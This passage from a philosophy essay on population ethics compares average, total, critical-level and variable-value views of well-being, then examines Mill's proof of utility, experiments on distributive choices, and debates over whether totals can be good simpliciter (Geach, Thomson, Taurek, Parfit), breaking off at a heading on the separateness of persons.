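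But if the dead count, they affect whether it is good to have a child. Suppose Ann and Bob could have a child whose life would be at level 6. The child would raise the average if all lives so far have averaged 5, but lower it if they have averaged 7. Ann and Bob would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although the Egyptians have nothing to do with how the child's life goes. An averager could instead count only people alive now or later. That would avoid both problems, but the ranking of two possible futures could then change just because somebody had died.

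Averaging can also favour creating suffering over creating happiness. In an example from *In Defense of Repugnance*, we must add either a million people with a well-being of −10, who will wish they were dead, or two million people at 10, who will be glad to be alive. If a million people at 100 already exist, the first option gives an average of 45 and the second gives 40, so averaging favours the first. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and according to the essay, it follows if the average has any weight at all.

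An averager could reply that both additions make things worse and the first does less damage. This reply doesn't work if everyone is already in agony. If a million people are at −100, adding a million more at −90 raises the average to −95, so the averager must say that the addition makes the world better. I find this the most serious objection to the average, because nobody gains and a million more people suffer.

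### Testing the total

On the total view, the value of an extra life depends only on how good that life is. A life above zero makes the world better, whatever the Egyptians were like. The main cost is the Repugnant Conclusion, but there is an argument for it that doesn't assume totals matter:

1. Start with ten people at 10.
2. Add ten people at 4 without affecting the first ten. The newcomers have good lives and harm nobody, so this doesn't seem worse.
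3. Bring all twenty people to 7.5. This seems better, since the average rises from 7 to 7.5, the total rises from 140 to 150, and everyone is equal.
4. So twenty people at 7.5 are better than ten at 10.

Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. According to the encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), the third step is hard to deny because it raises both average and total well-being and makes the population more equal. Critics more often reject the second step. Anyone who judges populations by average well-being must reject it, because adding people with a well-being of 4 lowers the average from 10 to 7.

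Armstrong objects that we have to be almost certain of every step in a very long series. At some step, levelling down means the world loses its last opera and its last copy of *The Lord of the Rings*. He also thinks we can consistently approve of sharing with poorer people who already exist, but refuse to create them because we would then have to share. This view blocks the conclusion, but it makes the acceptability of creating the newcomers depend on whether we could redistribute later.

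His other objection is that, on the total view, painlessly killing someone and creating an equally happy person is morally neutral. Suppose Ann would get 80 units of well-being over her life. If somebody kills her halfway through, when she has had 40, a replacement who gets another 40 brings the total back to 80. He says the total view also implies that if we could kill a billion people to create a billion and one, we should. To rule out grief, he imagines killing whole families and communities at once.

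In reality, killing on this scale would destroy skills and institutions that other people depend on. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, Ann's death also defeats her plans, so her replacement would have to be much better off to make up for it. Defenders of the total view can also reject consequentialism. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, they can then rank outcomes and still accept limits on how we may pursue the best one, so the total view need not recommend murder. But suppose lightning kills Ann and, as a result, somebody else has a child who gets 40. The total view still implies that the outcome is no worse than if Ann had lived, and many people would disagree.

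The strongest argument for the total is that its rivals have worse problems. Several philosophers have proved that no ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions about population. According to Greaves, every known theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something very similar, and the total satisfies all the other conditions. Tännsjö (2002) accepts the conclusion in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion*. Some defenders suspect that our intuitions about it come from bias. We can imagine a drab life, but we probably can't imagine the difference between ten billion lives and a trillion.

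The average also gives strange results under risk. Suppose a coin toss determines how Ann and Bob fare:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | Ann 11, Bob 5 | Ann 1, no Bob | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Plan G | Ann 10, no Bob | Ann 0, Bob 4 | 6 | 7 |

Ann is better off under F whichever way the coin lands. Bob has the same chance of existing under either plan, and he is better off under F if he exists. Yet the expected average is higher under G. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives the rule of maximizing the expected total from dominance principles, which require us to choose a prospect that is better in ways like those that favor F.

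### Compromises between the two

A variable-value rule multiplies average well-being by a function of population size that rises quickly at first and then levels off. If that function is 100n/(n + 100), where n is the number of people, the result is close to the total for a handful of people and close to a fixed multiple of the average for billions. A thousand people with well-being of 10 score about 909, while any number of people with well-being of 1 score less than 100. The rule therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Greaves notes that it still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) apply such rules using plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. They find implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

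Theodore Sider described a rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and never counts adding a good life as making things worse. It ranks good lives from best to worst and gives each one less weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.1, an outcome with two people at 100 and 20 scores about 118, while an outcome with the same two people both at 61 scores about 116. The rule therefore favours the unequal outcome, even though its total well-being is lower. Sider offered the rule only to show that such a rule was possible.

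*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) proves that a ranking can avoid both conclusions and still satisfy anonymity, the Pareto principle, the transfer principle and a form of continuity. It also identifies axioms that make this impossible, so the choice of rule depends partly on which of those axioms we can give up.

### Where zero is

If we accept the principle of invariance and have only an interval scale, we have little choice but to use the average. Nebel cites a result by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given modest assumptions, adding people above the average is then good and adding people below it is bad. We can see why if we rank fixed populations by their sums and assume that there is always some level at which an extra person would make no difference:

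1. Suppose everyone is at 0. If an extra person at 1 made no difference, then after we doubled all the numbers, an extra person at 2 would make no difference. But the existing people would still be at 0, so the level would have to be both 1 and 2. Only 0 avoids this contradiction.
2. The position of zero is arbitrary, so the same is true of any level that everyone shares. If everyone is at 6, an extra person at 6 makes no difference.
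3. The profile (9, 6, 3) is as good as (6, 6, 6), and (9, 6, 3, 6) is as good as (6, 6, 6, 6), because the sums are equal. So adding a person at the average makes no difference to an unequal population either.

To compare two populations of different sizes, we can add people to the smaller one, each with its average level of well-being, until the sizes match. Its average stays the same, so comparing the sums then gives the same result as comparing the averages.

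Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion needs more information than an interval scale provides. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) suggests getting it from a norm that restricts how we may assign the numbers. The obvious norm is to assign 0 to a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A small error in placing this zero can change which population has the higher total. Ten people at 10 have a total of 100, and a hundred people at 2 have a total of 200. If a neutral life is really at 1 on that scale, the totals become 90 and 100, and the larger population still has the higher total. If it is at 1.2, they become 88 and 80, and the smaller population does. We can't tell from a survey that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 which rating is neutral.

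Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, call a life neutral if a rational, informed and self-interested person would prefer not to have the experiences of any worse life. They distinguish this neutral level from the critical level, at which adding a person leaves the outcome exactly as good. The two levels are the same on the total view, but they can differ. Nebel mentions an argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that existing can be better for someone than not existing, even if adding that person doesn't make the outcome better.

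Critical-level utilitarians accept such a gap and subtract a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding. If the critical level is 2, ten people at 10 score 80 and a hundred people at 2 score 0. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal population ethics*, derive rules of this general kind from a framework in which the well-being of the dead can't affect how we rank what we can still do. Such rules therefore avoid the problem about the Egyptians.

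It is hard to decide how high to set the critical level. If it is barely above neutral, enough lives just above it still outweigh any number of excellent ones. If it is high, adding good lives that fall below it counts as making things worse. With a critical level of 10, a thousand people in torment at −100 score −110,000, while 23,000 people with decent lives at 5 score −115,000, so the rule ranks the decent lives as the worse outcome.

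Adding up incomes puts zero in the wrong place, because people need some income for life to be worth living. A destitute person with any income at all raises the total, so adding them counts as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues prove a more general result about rankings that use only incomes and must hold at any prices. Halving everyone's income can't change such a ranking, because it has the same effect as doubling all prices. If adding someone was ever an improvement, it still is after all incomes have shrunk almost to nothing. The ranking must therefore either favour adding some people whose lives aren't worth living or treat adding anyone as bad.

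### Who counts, and for how long

Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose would avoid these problems, but in a case Greaves discusses, it makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other options are available. Suppose Ann and Bob are both at 9 in the first outcome, while Ann is at 10 and Bob at 1 in the second. If we can also choose an outcome in which Bob never exists, only Ann counts, and the second outcome is better. Without that option, Bob counts too, and the first is better, with a total of 18 rather than 11. Counting only people alive today is even less plausible, because then it would not matter whether people born in the next century live in bliss or in hell.

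Parfit thought it shouldn't matter which particular people exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, he compared a pregnant woman who can have treatment for her child's sake with a woman who can get the same benefit by postponing pregnancy and having a different child. He believed that if the first woman should have the treatment, the second should wait.

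We also seem to have little reason to count only humans. Clemens and Pritchett looked past national borders because places don't have well-being. If animals can feel pleasure and pain, this reason doesn't exclude them, and we can compute a sum or an average across species. Suppose ten people at 10 keep a hundred hens at 1, and a new kind of farm raises each person to 10.5 but lowers each hen to −1. The human total rises from 100 to 105, while the total for everyone falls from 200 to 5. We might doubt that we can measure hens and people in the same unit, but that doesn't justify giving hens a weight of exactly zero, as we do when we leave them out. A government may have special duties to its own citizens, and perhaps people have special duties to other people. Those duties would explain whom we should help first, but they wouldn't show that an animal's suffering makes the world no worse.

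Finally, we have to decide whether to count lives or periods of time, for example when comparing one person who lives 80 years at level 6 with two people who live 40 years each at level 7.

| | One long life | Two short lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all years | 480 | 560 |
| Average per year lived | 6 | 7 |
| Average per life | 480 | 280 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 per year | 320 | 400 |
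| Total above a critical level of 100 per life | 380 | 360 |

A hedonist who thinks only moments of feeling matter has no reason to care how years are divided between people, so they should choose the two short lives. Someone who values whole lives may prefer the long one, and can explain why replacing Ann is a loss. The average per life drops from 80 to 40 when her replacement arrives. A critical level per life also tends to favor the long life, because we subtract it twice when there are two lives. Averaging over years instead brings back the problem about killing. If the average year is at 6 and Ann's remaining years would be at 5, her death raises the average, even though she would have enjoyed those years.

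## Whether anyone cares about the total or the average

Suppose a policy changes the well-being of three strangers from (9, 6, 4) to (9, 7, 4). Most people who heard about it would be glad for the second stranger, but few would be glad that the total had risen from 19 to 20. Critics often have this contrast in mind when they say that nobody cares about aggregate happiness. Whether people care about the total is a separate question from whether it is valuable.

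People can favour higher totals for different reasons. Suppose Ann wants the total itself to be as high as possible, while Bob wants each person to do well and cares equally about every point of well-being, whoever gets it. Both prefer (9, 6, 4) to (7, 6, 5), Ann because the total is 19 rather than 18, and Bob because the first person's gain of two points outweighs the third person's loss of one. As long as the same people exist in every outcome, Ann and Bob will always choose alike, so we can't tell from their choices which of them cares about the total. They may disagree about whether to add a fourth person at level 5 to (9, 6, 4). Ann wants to, because the total rises to 24. If Bob cares only about the people who already exist, the higher total gives him no reason to add anyone.

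Cat cares most about whoever is worst off and uses the total only to break ties. She prefers (9, 6, 4) to (7, 7, 4) because the lowest level is 4 in both and the first has the higher total, but she prefers (7, 6, 5) to either because its lowest level is 5. A rule can be a sensible tie-breaker even if nobody wants what it measures. For example, football leagues often use goal difference to separate teams with equal points, though hardly any supporter wants goal difference for its own sake.

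### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to get from what people want to the claim that the general happiness is good. He thought that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove", but that we can give evidence for one:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
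2. Each person desires their own happiness, so far as they believe they can attain it.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. So the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons."
5. People desire other things, such as virtue or money, only as means to happiness or as parts of it. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

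G. E. Moore attacked the first step in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism*. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means deserving to be desired, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. People also have bad desires, so wanting something doesn't show that it is good.

In *The Alleged Fallacies in Mill's "Utilitarianism"* (1908), James Seth defends Mill against the charge that he confused the two meanings of "desirable". On Seth's reading, Mill assumed that whatever we ought to desire must be something we can desire. If people can desire only pleasure, then there is nothing else they ought to desire. This argument is valid, but it depends on a very strong claim about human psychology. Mill accepted that only observation of ourselves and others could settle whether the claim is true, and Sidgwick, also a utilitarian, thought it was false.

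The fourth step matters more to whether people care about the total. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, points out that Mill's whole book requires each individual to aim at the general happiness. But many desires for different parts of the general happiness don't add up to a desire for the whole. If Ann wants to be at 9, Bob wants to be at 6 and Cat wants to be at 4, none of them desires a total of 19. Nor can the group want what none of its members wants. So even if people's desires were good evidence of what is desirable, Mill would have given no such evidence for the general happiness.

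Seth quotes John Dewey, who accepted that everyone seeks their own happiness but added that "it hardly follows that every man wants all to be happy." Seth also quotes J. S. Mackenzie, who objected that the aggregate of all persons is nobody, so nothing can be good for it. F. H. Bradley, in *Ethical Studies* (1876), compared Mill's reasoning to arguing that when several pigs eat from one trough, each wants the food of all because each wants its own.

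Bradley also thought that Mill's psychology made the gap impossible to close, and he concluded that the utilitarian's heart "is in the right place, but the brain is wanting." If people can desire only their own pleasure, they can want other people's pleasure only as a means to their own. If they can want other people's pleasure for its own sake, then the proof's premise that they desire only their own is false.

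### What Mill said he meant

Henry Jones wrote to ask Mill about the fourth step. Mill replied in 1868 that he had meant only that since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, "the sum of all these goods must be a good." He hadn't meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, although he thought it would be in a well-educated society. Bradley quotes the sentence about the sum in a note he later added to his book.

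The letter answers the charge that Mill inferred a universal desire for the general happiness from each person's desire for their own. It also means that the proof doesn't support the claim that people want the total. Someone who thinks nobody cares about the total can accept the first three steps, and even the fourth if it means only that several good things together are good.

Bradley objected that the word "since" in Mill's letter still separates the sum from the goods that make it up, and that Mill makes the sum a good to the aggregate as distinct from the individual people. Bradley is right that the letter contains an inference. Mill assumes that the goods of different people form a sum, which Nebel's work gives us reason to doubt, and that the sum is itself a good. But Mill could have made a more modest claim without either assumption. If Ann's happiness is good, and so is Bob's, then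 a world in which both are happy contains two good things. That would be enough for Bob's way of caring about people, although it wouldn't settle what to do when helping one of them harms the other.

Seth had already proposed a similar reading of the proof. He argued that in this chapter Mill was defending only hedonism, the view that happiness is the one thing good as an end, and wasn't yet trying to show that each person should pursue everyone's happiness. The text supports him. Right after the fourth step, Mill claims only to have shown that happiness is "one of the ends of conduct", and he ends the chapter by saying that nothing is good for human beings unless it is pleasant or a means to pleasure.

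But Seth's defence has two drawbacks. He describes the general happiness as the object of "aggregate or collective" desire, and Sidgwick had already denied that there is any such desire over and above the desires of individuals. Mill avoids this problem in his letter by talking about goods instead of desires. Seth must also accept that Mill offers no formal proof of utilitarianism itself. In Seth's view, Mill thought such a proof neither possible nor necessary, and thought that once we know happiness is the only good, we naturally conclude that more of it is better, whoever has it. An egoist, who thinks each person should pursue only their own happiness, could accept that happiness is the only good for anyone and still reject that conclusion.

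Alican (1994), in *Mill's Principle of Utility*, defends the proof at book length against the charges that Mill equivocated on "desirable", reasoned badly from parts to wholes, and defined "good" as "desired". One reason to look for a kinder reading is that Mill wrote a leading textbook of logic, yet critics find all three blunders in a single paragraph. Alican also warns against answering the charges with separate readings that don't fit together. The warning applies here because, if Mill meant only that the sum of many goods is a good, we can't also use the same sentence to show that each of us has a reason to want the sum.

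Sidgwick thought that only a separate moral principle could fill the gap. His principle, which he called Rational Benevolence, was that I should give another person's good as much weight as an equal good of my own. He considered it self-evident to anyone who reflects carefully. It doesn't depend on what people want, so a survey showing that nobody cares about the general happiness wouldn't refute it. It also requires each of us to care about other individuals, so a person could follow it by being like Bob, without caring about the total.

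### How someone could come to want a total

In the chapter that contains the proof, Mill says that each ingredient of happiness is desirable in itself, and not merely as "swelling an aggregate." We want music and health for themselves, as parts of what makes us happy, and not as means to some collective thing called happiness. Mill was talking about one person's happiness, but a utilitarian could say the same about a population. On this view, Ann's happiness and Bob's happiness are each worth wanting for their own sake, and not as means of increasing a world total.

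Mill's account of money also suggests how someone could come to want a total for its own sake. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Because they constantly associate it with what it buys, some people come to want money itself, and the wish to own it can become stronger than the wish to spend it. Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way, and that the love of virtue is good for everyone, whereas the love of money often makes a person harmful to others.

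An official who spends years trying to raise average life satisfaction might similarly come to care about the figure itself. At first she wants a higher average because it means that people are doing better. Later, a rise might please her even if it happened only because unhappy people had moved abroad. She would then be a counterexample to the claim that nobody wants the aggregate. But a utilitarian would not endorse her desire, because, like the miser's, it would have lost its connection to what made its object worth wanting.

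Seth cites Mill's discussion of a different kind of concern, the natural "feeling of unity" with other people, which Mill hoped and expected would become the main motive for utilitarian conduct. Mill even worried that devotion to humanity might grow strong enough to interfere with individual freedom. Someone with this feeling wants other people to be happy, which could explain why they would work for the general happiness without caring about its size.

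### Whether anyone can want a sum of pleasures

Some philosophers went further than saying that people don't want sums of pleasure and argued that they can't. T. H. Green made the argument in *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), about one person's pleasures. He started from a theory that many hedonists accepted, that every desire is a desire for some pleasure the person remembers or imagines:

1. To imagine a pleasure is to imagine some particular feeling, and it has to leave the mind before another can take its place.
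2. Nobody can feel a sum of pleasures, because each pleasure is over before we can enjoy the next. "A sum of pleasures is not a pleasure."
3. So nobody can imagine feeling a sum of pleasures.
4. If we can desire only pleasures that we can imagine feeling, then nobody can desire a sum of them.

If people desire only pleasures, the most that anyone can want is the most intense single pleasure they can imagine. The hedonist therefore can't also say that people most desire the greatest sum of pleasures.

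Green accepted that people can desire a sum of pleasures, since a person can think of himself as lasting through many pleasures and want to enjoy them one after another. But he argued that this desire isn't a response to any imagined feeling, so it must come from a different source, which he called the desire for self-satisfaction. His argument is therefore no objection to anyone who thinks that people can want things other than feelings.

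Bradley made a similar argument using apples. If we tell a boy to bring as many apples as he can carry out of a room, he will come back with a definite number. If we tell him to get all the pleasures he can, he never has them all at once, because the earlier ones are gone by the time the later ones arrive. There are always more to come while he is alive, and he has none when he is dead. Bradley thought that if the greatest sum of pleasure is a fiction for one person, it must be even more so for "the whole sentient creation".

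Sidgwick replied elsewhere in *Methods of Ethics* that hours and days also come one after another, yet it would be absurd to deny that we can add them. Green had conceded that we can add pleasures "in thought", and Sidgwick said this was all a hedonist needs. No hedonist had supposed that a person could enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once, and an aim doesn't have to be something we reach at a particular moment. We can aim to increase the balance of pleasure over pain as long as what we do now can affect it.

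Sidgwick's reply seems right. A patient who chooses four days of pain over ten wants fewer painful days, even though he would never have had all ten at once. Bradley came to doubt his own argument too, admitting in a later note that even if pleasures exist only as passing feelings, it doesn't follow that nobody can aim at a surplus of them over a period. He still objected that hedonists leave out everything except pleasure, but that isn't an objection to counting pleasure.

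Nobody lives through different people's pleasures, even in succession, as one person lives through their own. But people can still want a higher total, because they often want things that nobody will experience. Someone can want polio to disappear from the world, although nobody will ever feel its worldwide absence. Critics who argue that nobody wants the total because nobody experiences it need another premise, such as Green's supposition that people can desire only feelings, which Green himself thought was false.

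Green's observations about what people do want are more useful to those critics. Green says that a man who turns down a pleasure for the sake of his future thinks of himself as living an enjoyable life and doesn't want to interrupt it. He doesn't compare two sums of pleasure and pick the larger. Usually he is thinking about the things that interest him most, not about pleasure. Green's main example is a man who works for his family's welfare and hopes that welfare will continue after he dies. Even if the man believes that his family's welfare consists entirely of pleasures, he isn't trying to get any pleasure for himself.

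This fits Bob better than Ann, since the man cares about particular people. But Green relied mostly on introspection, and he acknowledged that many "enlightened persons" said their only idea of a true good was the greatest sum of pleasures. He replied that they had confused wanting something with wanting the pleasure of getting it. Some of them may have, but unless all of them did, at least a few people have wanted a sum, and the claim that nobody does is false as it stands.

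### What people choose for groups

Experiments can provide more evidence of how common each attitude is. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer report experiments modeled on Rawls's original position, with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one unanimously. The experimenters then assigned each member at random to an income class and paid them accordingly, so nobody knew in advance whether they would be rich or poor.

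The groups could choose to maximise the average income, maximise the lowest income, or maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between the richest and the poorest. An invented example with three equally common incomes, in thousands of dollars, illustrates how the first two principles differ from an average with a guaranteed minimum:

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Which principle selects it |
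|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 10 | 30 | Maximise the average |
| 18, 22, 35 | 18 | 25 | Maximise the average, with a minimum of 15 |
| 20, 21, 22 | 20 | 21 | Maximise the lowest income |

Roughly three quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Very few wanted to maximise the lowest income, the principle closest to what Rawls expected.

Like Harsanyi's observer, these students didn't know which position they would get, so even a completely selfish student who didn't mind risk would have voted for the highest average, and one who disliked risk would have wanted a minimum as well. The result is good evidence that people accept the average as a guide once nobody can fall too low, much as Cat accepts the total, but it is little evidence that they want a high average for its own sake. The students were also dividing money, not well-being.

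Experiments in which people divide money between others remove the selfish motive. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden (2020) asked Americans and Norwegians whether to redistribute earnings between two workers who had done a real job. Luck had determined who was paid in some cases, and performance in others. In a further version, redistributing the money destroyed part of it. If people cared mainly about the total, this loss should have made them much less willing to redistribute. In both countries, the loss affected their choices far less than whether the inequality came from luck or performance. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, but the two groups gave similar weight to efficiency.

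These participants were thinking about what each worker should get, and most were willing to accept a smaller total to achieve that. This counts against the idea that people generally want the largest total, at least when the total is a small sum of money. It doesn't show that they would accept the same losses if the stakes were years of life or severe pain.

Neither experiment changes how many people exist, so neither can distinguish Ann from Bob. Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin (2022) did vary the population in *Population ethical intuitions*, which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They preferred populations with higher total happiness, and also ones with higher average happiness. They gave suffering more weight than happiness, and judged a population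 good overall only if happy people clearly outnumbered unhappy ones.

We would expect Ann to share the preference for creating happy people, which is hard to explain if people care only about those who already exist. But Bob could share it too if he also cares about people who might exist. He might be glad, for the child's sake, that a happy child was born. Total well-being can rise only if someone's life gets better, a good life begins or a bad one drops out of the count, so anyone who approves of the rise can always point to a particular life instead of the total.

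The average is easier to test, because it can rise when nobody gains. Caviola and colleagues described a world full of miserable people and asked about adding more people who would suffer slightly less. Participants tended to judge the addition an improvement, although it helped nobody. Concern for individuals can't explain that judgement, so the participants seem to have been responding to the average itself. However, prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. Some may have used the average as a quick way to judge how well people live, which usually works, and may have noticed only on reflection that here a better average meant more suffering.

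## Whether a total can be good if it is good for nobody

Something can be valuable even if few people want it, so evidence about people's wishes can't show that a total is worthless. Critics who deny its value usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Whatever is good is good for someone.
2. Humanity is not a someone. It has no life of its own that could go well or badly, so a higher total isn't good for humanity.
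3. Each person has only their own well-being, so a higher total isn't good for any individual either.
4. So a higher total is not, as such, good.

The words "as such" are important because the critic can agree, when (9, 6, 4) becomes (9, 7, 4), that something good has happened to the second person, and denies only that the higher total is a further good. The argument matters more when people's interests conflict. The sum ranks (9, 6, 4) above (7, 6, 5), although the third person is worse off, and a critic can ask for whom the first outcome is better overall. The first person has two more and the third has one less, so the net gain of one does not go to anybody.

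Something is good simpliciter if it is good without being good for anyone in particular. The argument's first premise is that nothing is good in this way, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

### Calling something simply good

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that we talk nonsense when we call an event simply good. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. But you can't find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" is more like "big", because we have to know what kind of thing we are judging. A big flea, for example, isn't a big animal. Geach thought the word "event" was too empty to give us a standard. He held that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate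 for a man who wanted divine worship, but that asking whether it was a good event "would be senseless".

Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, used this idea to argue against consequentialism, the view that we ought to do whatever makes the world best. In her view, a good thing is always good in some way, such as good for Alfred, good at chess or good for making cheesecake. If St Francis and chocolate shared a single property of goodness, we could ask which was better, and that question makes no sense. When one team beats another, the winners' supporters call the result good and the losers' supporters call it bad. Thomson sees no further question about whether the result was simply good.

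Thomson also considers ranking events by how good or bad they are for everyone they affect, which is close to ranking them by total well-being. She objects to what this ranking implies, rather than calling it meaningless. Suppose I could gain a lot by making you suffer a small loss, and nobody else would be affected. The ranking implies that I ought to do it. She thinks the mere fact that I would gain more than you would lose doesn't even count in favour of doing it. A utilitarian can reply that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that one person's gain can justify another's loss. Thomson's example sounds worse than such a tax partly because the person who decides also profits.

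There are several replies to Thomson's claim about language. A nuclear missile can be a bad thing and an excellent missile, so "bad" doesn't always seem to mean bad of its kind. In *Simply Good*, Tucker (2017) agrees that the generic goodness Thomson attacks is incoherent. But he denies that her main target, G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*, was about that kind of goodness, so *Principia* may survive her criticism. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) argues that similar reasoning would count against plain moral obligation. We say that a chess player ought to castle and that a guest ought to send a thank-you letter, so someone could claim that "ought" always means "ought according to some set of rules". The paper concludes that the meanings of words neither rule out plain goodness nor guarantee it. That seems right, because even if English had no word for plain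 goodness, we could still wonder which of two outcomes a stranger with nothing at stake should hope for.

Philippa Foot told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like "the best state of affairs". According to Voorhoeve, she wanted to return talk of good states of affairs to its everyday use, describing what a benevolent person should want. Such a person, hearing about a flood, hopes that few people drowned. But benevolence is only one virtue, and a just person might refuse to kill someone even to bring about the outcome that a benevolent person would hope for. Scheffler (1985) reports that Foot felt the "spellbinding force" of the idea that we may always produce the best outcome, but believed that a morality centred on the virtues could break the spell.

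Foot objects to totals less than she seems to. If a benevolent person should hope for fewer deaths, then one outcome can be better than another in her sense even though no single person gets the whole benefit. But she denies that this settles what we should do.

### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek refused to add up what different people suffer. In his main example, someone owns a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance of surviving, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on the other side. Most people think it would be worse if the five died, but Taurek asks for whom. It would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David.

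Taurek contrasts people with objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. But when a person loses an arm, the loss matters to Taurek because it matters to that person. If five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's would have been, just as no number of people with mild headaches adds up to someone with a migraine. Sanders, in *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988), describes this as a distinction between losses to people, which don't add up, and losses of people, which we mustn't consider because that would treat people as objects. Sanders replies that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

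Taurek is right that nobody suffers the combined loss, but that alone doesn't show that we have no more reason to prevent five losses than one. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* defends a view close to Taurek's but rejects the argument that losses add up only if somebody undergoes all of them. Anyone who thinks that different people's losses add up will deny that somebody has to undergo them all.

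The better argument, according to the paper, comes from an essay by Taurek published after his death. Two people's weights add up to a combined weight, but their sprinting abilities don't add up to anything comparable to Usain Bolt's. Nor does the curiosity of two ordinary children seem to add up to that of the young Kurt Gödel, who was nicknamed "Mr Why" for his endless questions. The paper suggests that the moral importance of what happens to someone is more like curiosity than like weight, because it depends in complicated ways on that person's point of view. The analogy gives Taurek some support but isn't decisive. Sprinters' times do add up in a relay race, because a relay combines their runs. Nebel looked for a way to combine lives and left open whether well-being is similar.

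Frances Kamm has argued that we can judge outcomes without taking any one person's side, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019). Things get worse when Ann gets a headache, and worse again when Bob gets one too, although Ann's pain hasn't increased. Now suppose that whenever one of them gets a headache, the other's stops. Each change is bad for one and good for the other, but the situation seems just as bad as before, a judgement that doesn't depend on Ann's point of view or Bob's.

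Taurek can't accept that David's death would be exactly as bad as the death of one of the five, because the argument that Gustafsson built on would then show that the five deaths are worse than David's. He must therefore say that David's death is neither better nor worse than one of the other deaths, but also not exactly as bad. This is awkward for someone who claims equal concern for all six people. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argued that equal concern supports saving the larger number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

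Parfit also set out the argument that led Taurek to the coin. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm:

1. If the choice belonged to the man whose arm is in danger, he would be allowed to save his arm.
2. What we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do.
3. So it can't be true that we ought to save the other person's life.

Parfit asks whether our position could differ from this man's. One obvious difference is that it is his arm. People may be allowed to give extra weight to their own bodies and lives, and a friend may be allowed to share that partiality, but an official who hands out public medicine cannot justify partiality in this way.

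### The case for good simpliciter

Sidgwick defended Rational Benevolence by comparing people's goods from what he called the point of view of the universe. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica*. He thought that when we call a pleasure good for Ann, only the pleasure can belong to her. Its goodness can't be hers alone, because either it is good that the pleasure exists or it isn't. On this view, the critic has the relationship backwards, because nothing could be good for Ann unless it were good simpliciter.

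Moore also imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees must reject the claim that whatever is good is good for someone. But many utilitarians would disagree, since they think only well-being matters.

Ralf Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, criticises attempts to explain "good for Ann" as "good simpliciter and located in Ann's life". It is hard to say which goods are located in a life. For example, Ng's volunteer accepts a fatal mission to help his country. His sacrifice is part of his life and may be good, but it is bad for him. So we need a separate idea of what is good for a person. We may also need good simpliciter, and this problem gives us no reason to give it up.

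In Parfit's example of a woman who can postpone her pregnancy, waiting seems to lead to a better outcome, but it isn't better for either child, because only one of them will ever exist. A critic can still say that the later child's life is good for that child. The example is therefore compatible with the claim that whatever is good is good for someone, but not with the claim that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Critics need the second claim to show that we shouldn't rank outcomes by their totals.

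Utilitarians can even use the critic's opening claim. If we lower (9, 4) to (4, 4), nobody benefits, so a utilitarian may say that the new equality has no value. The same utilitarian can also say that saving five people is good for each of the five. The two sides still disagree about how to weigh these separate goods against what is good for David.

### The separateness of persons

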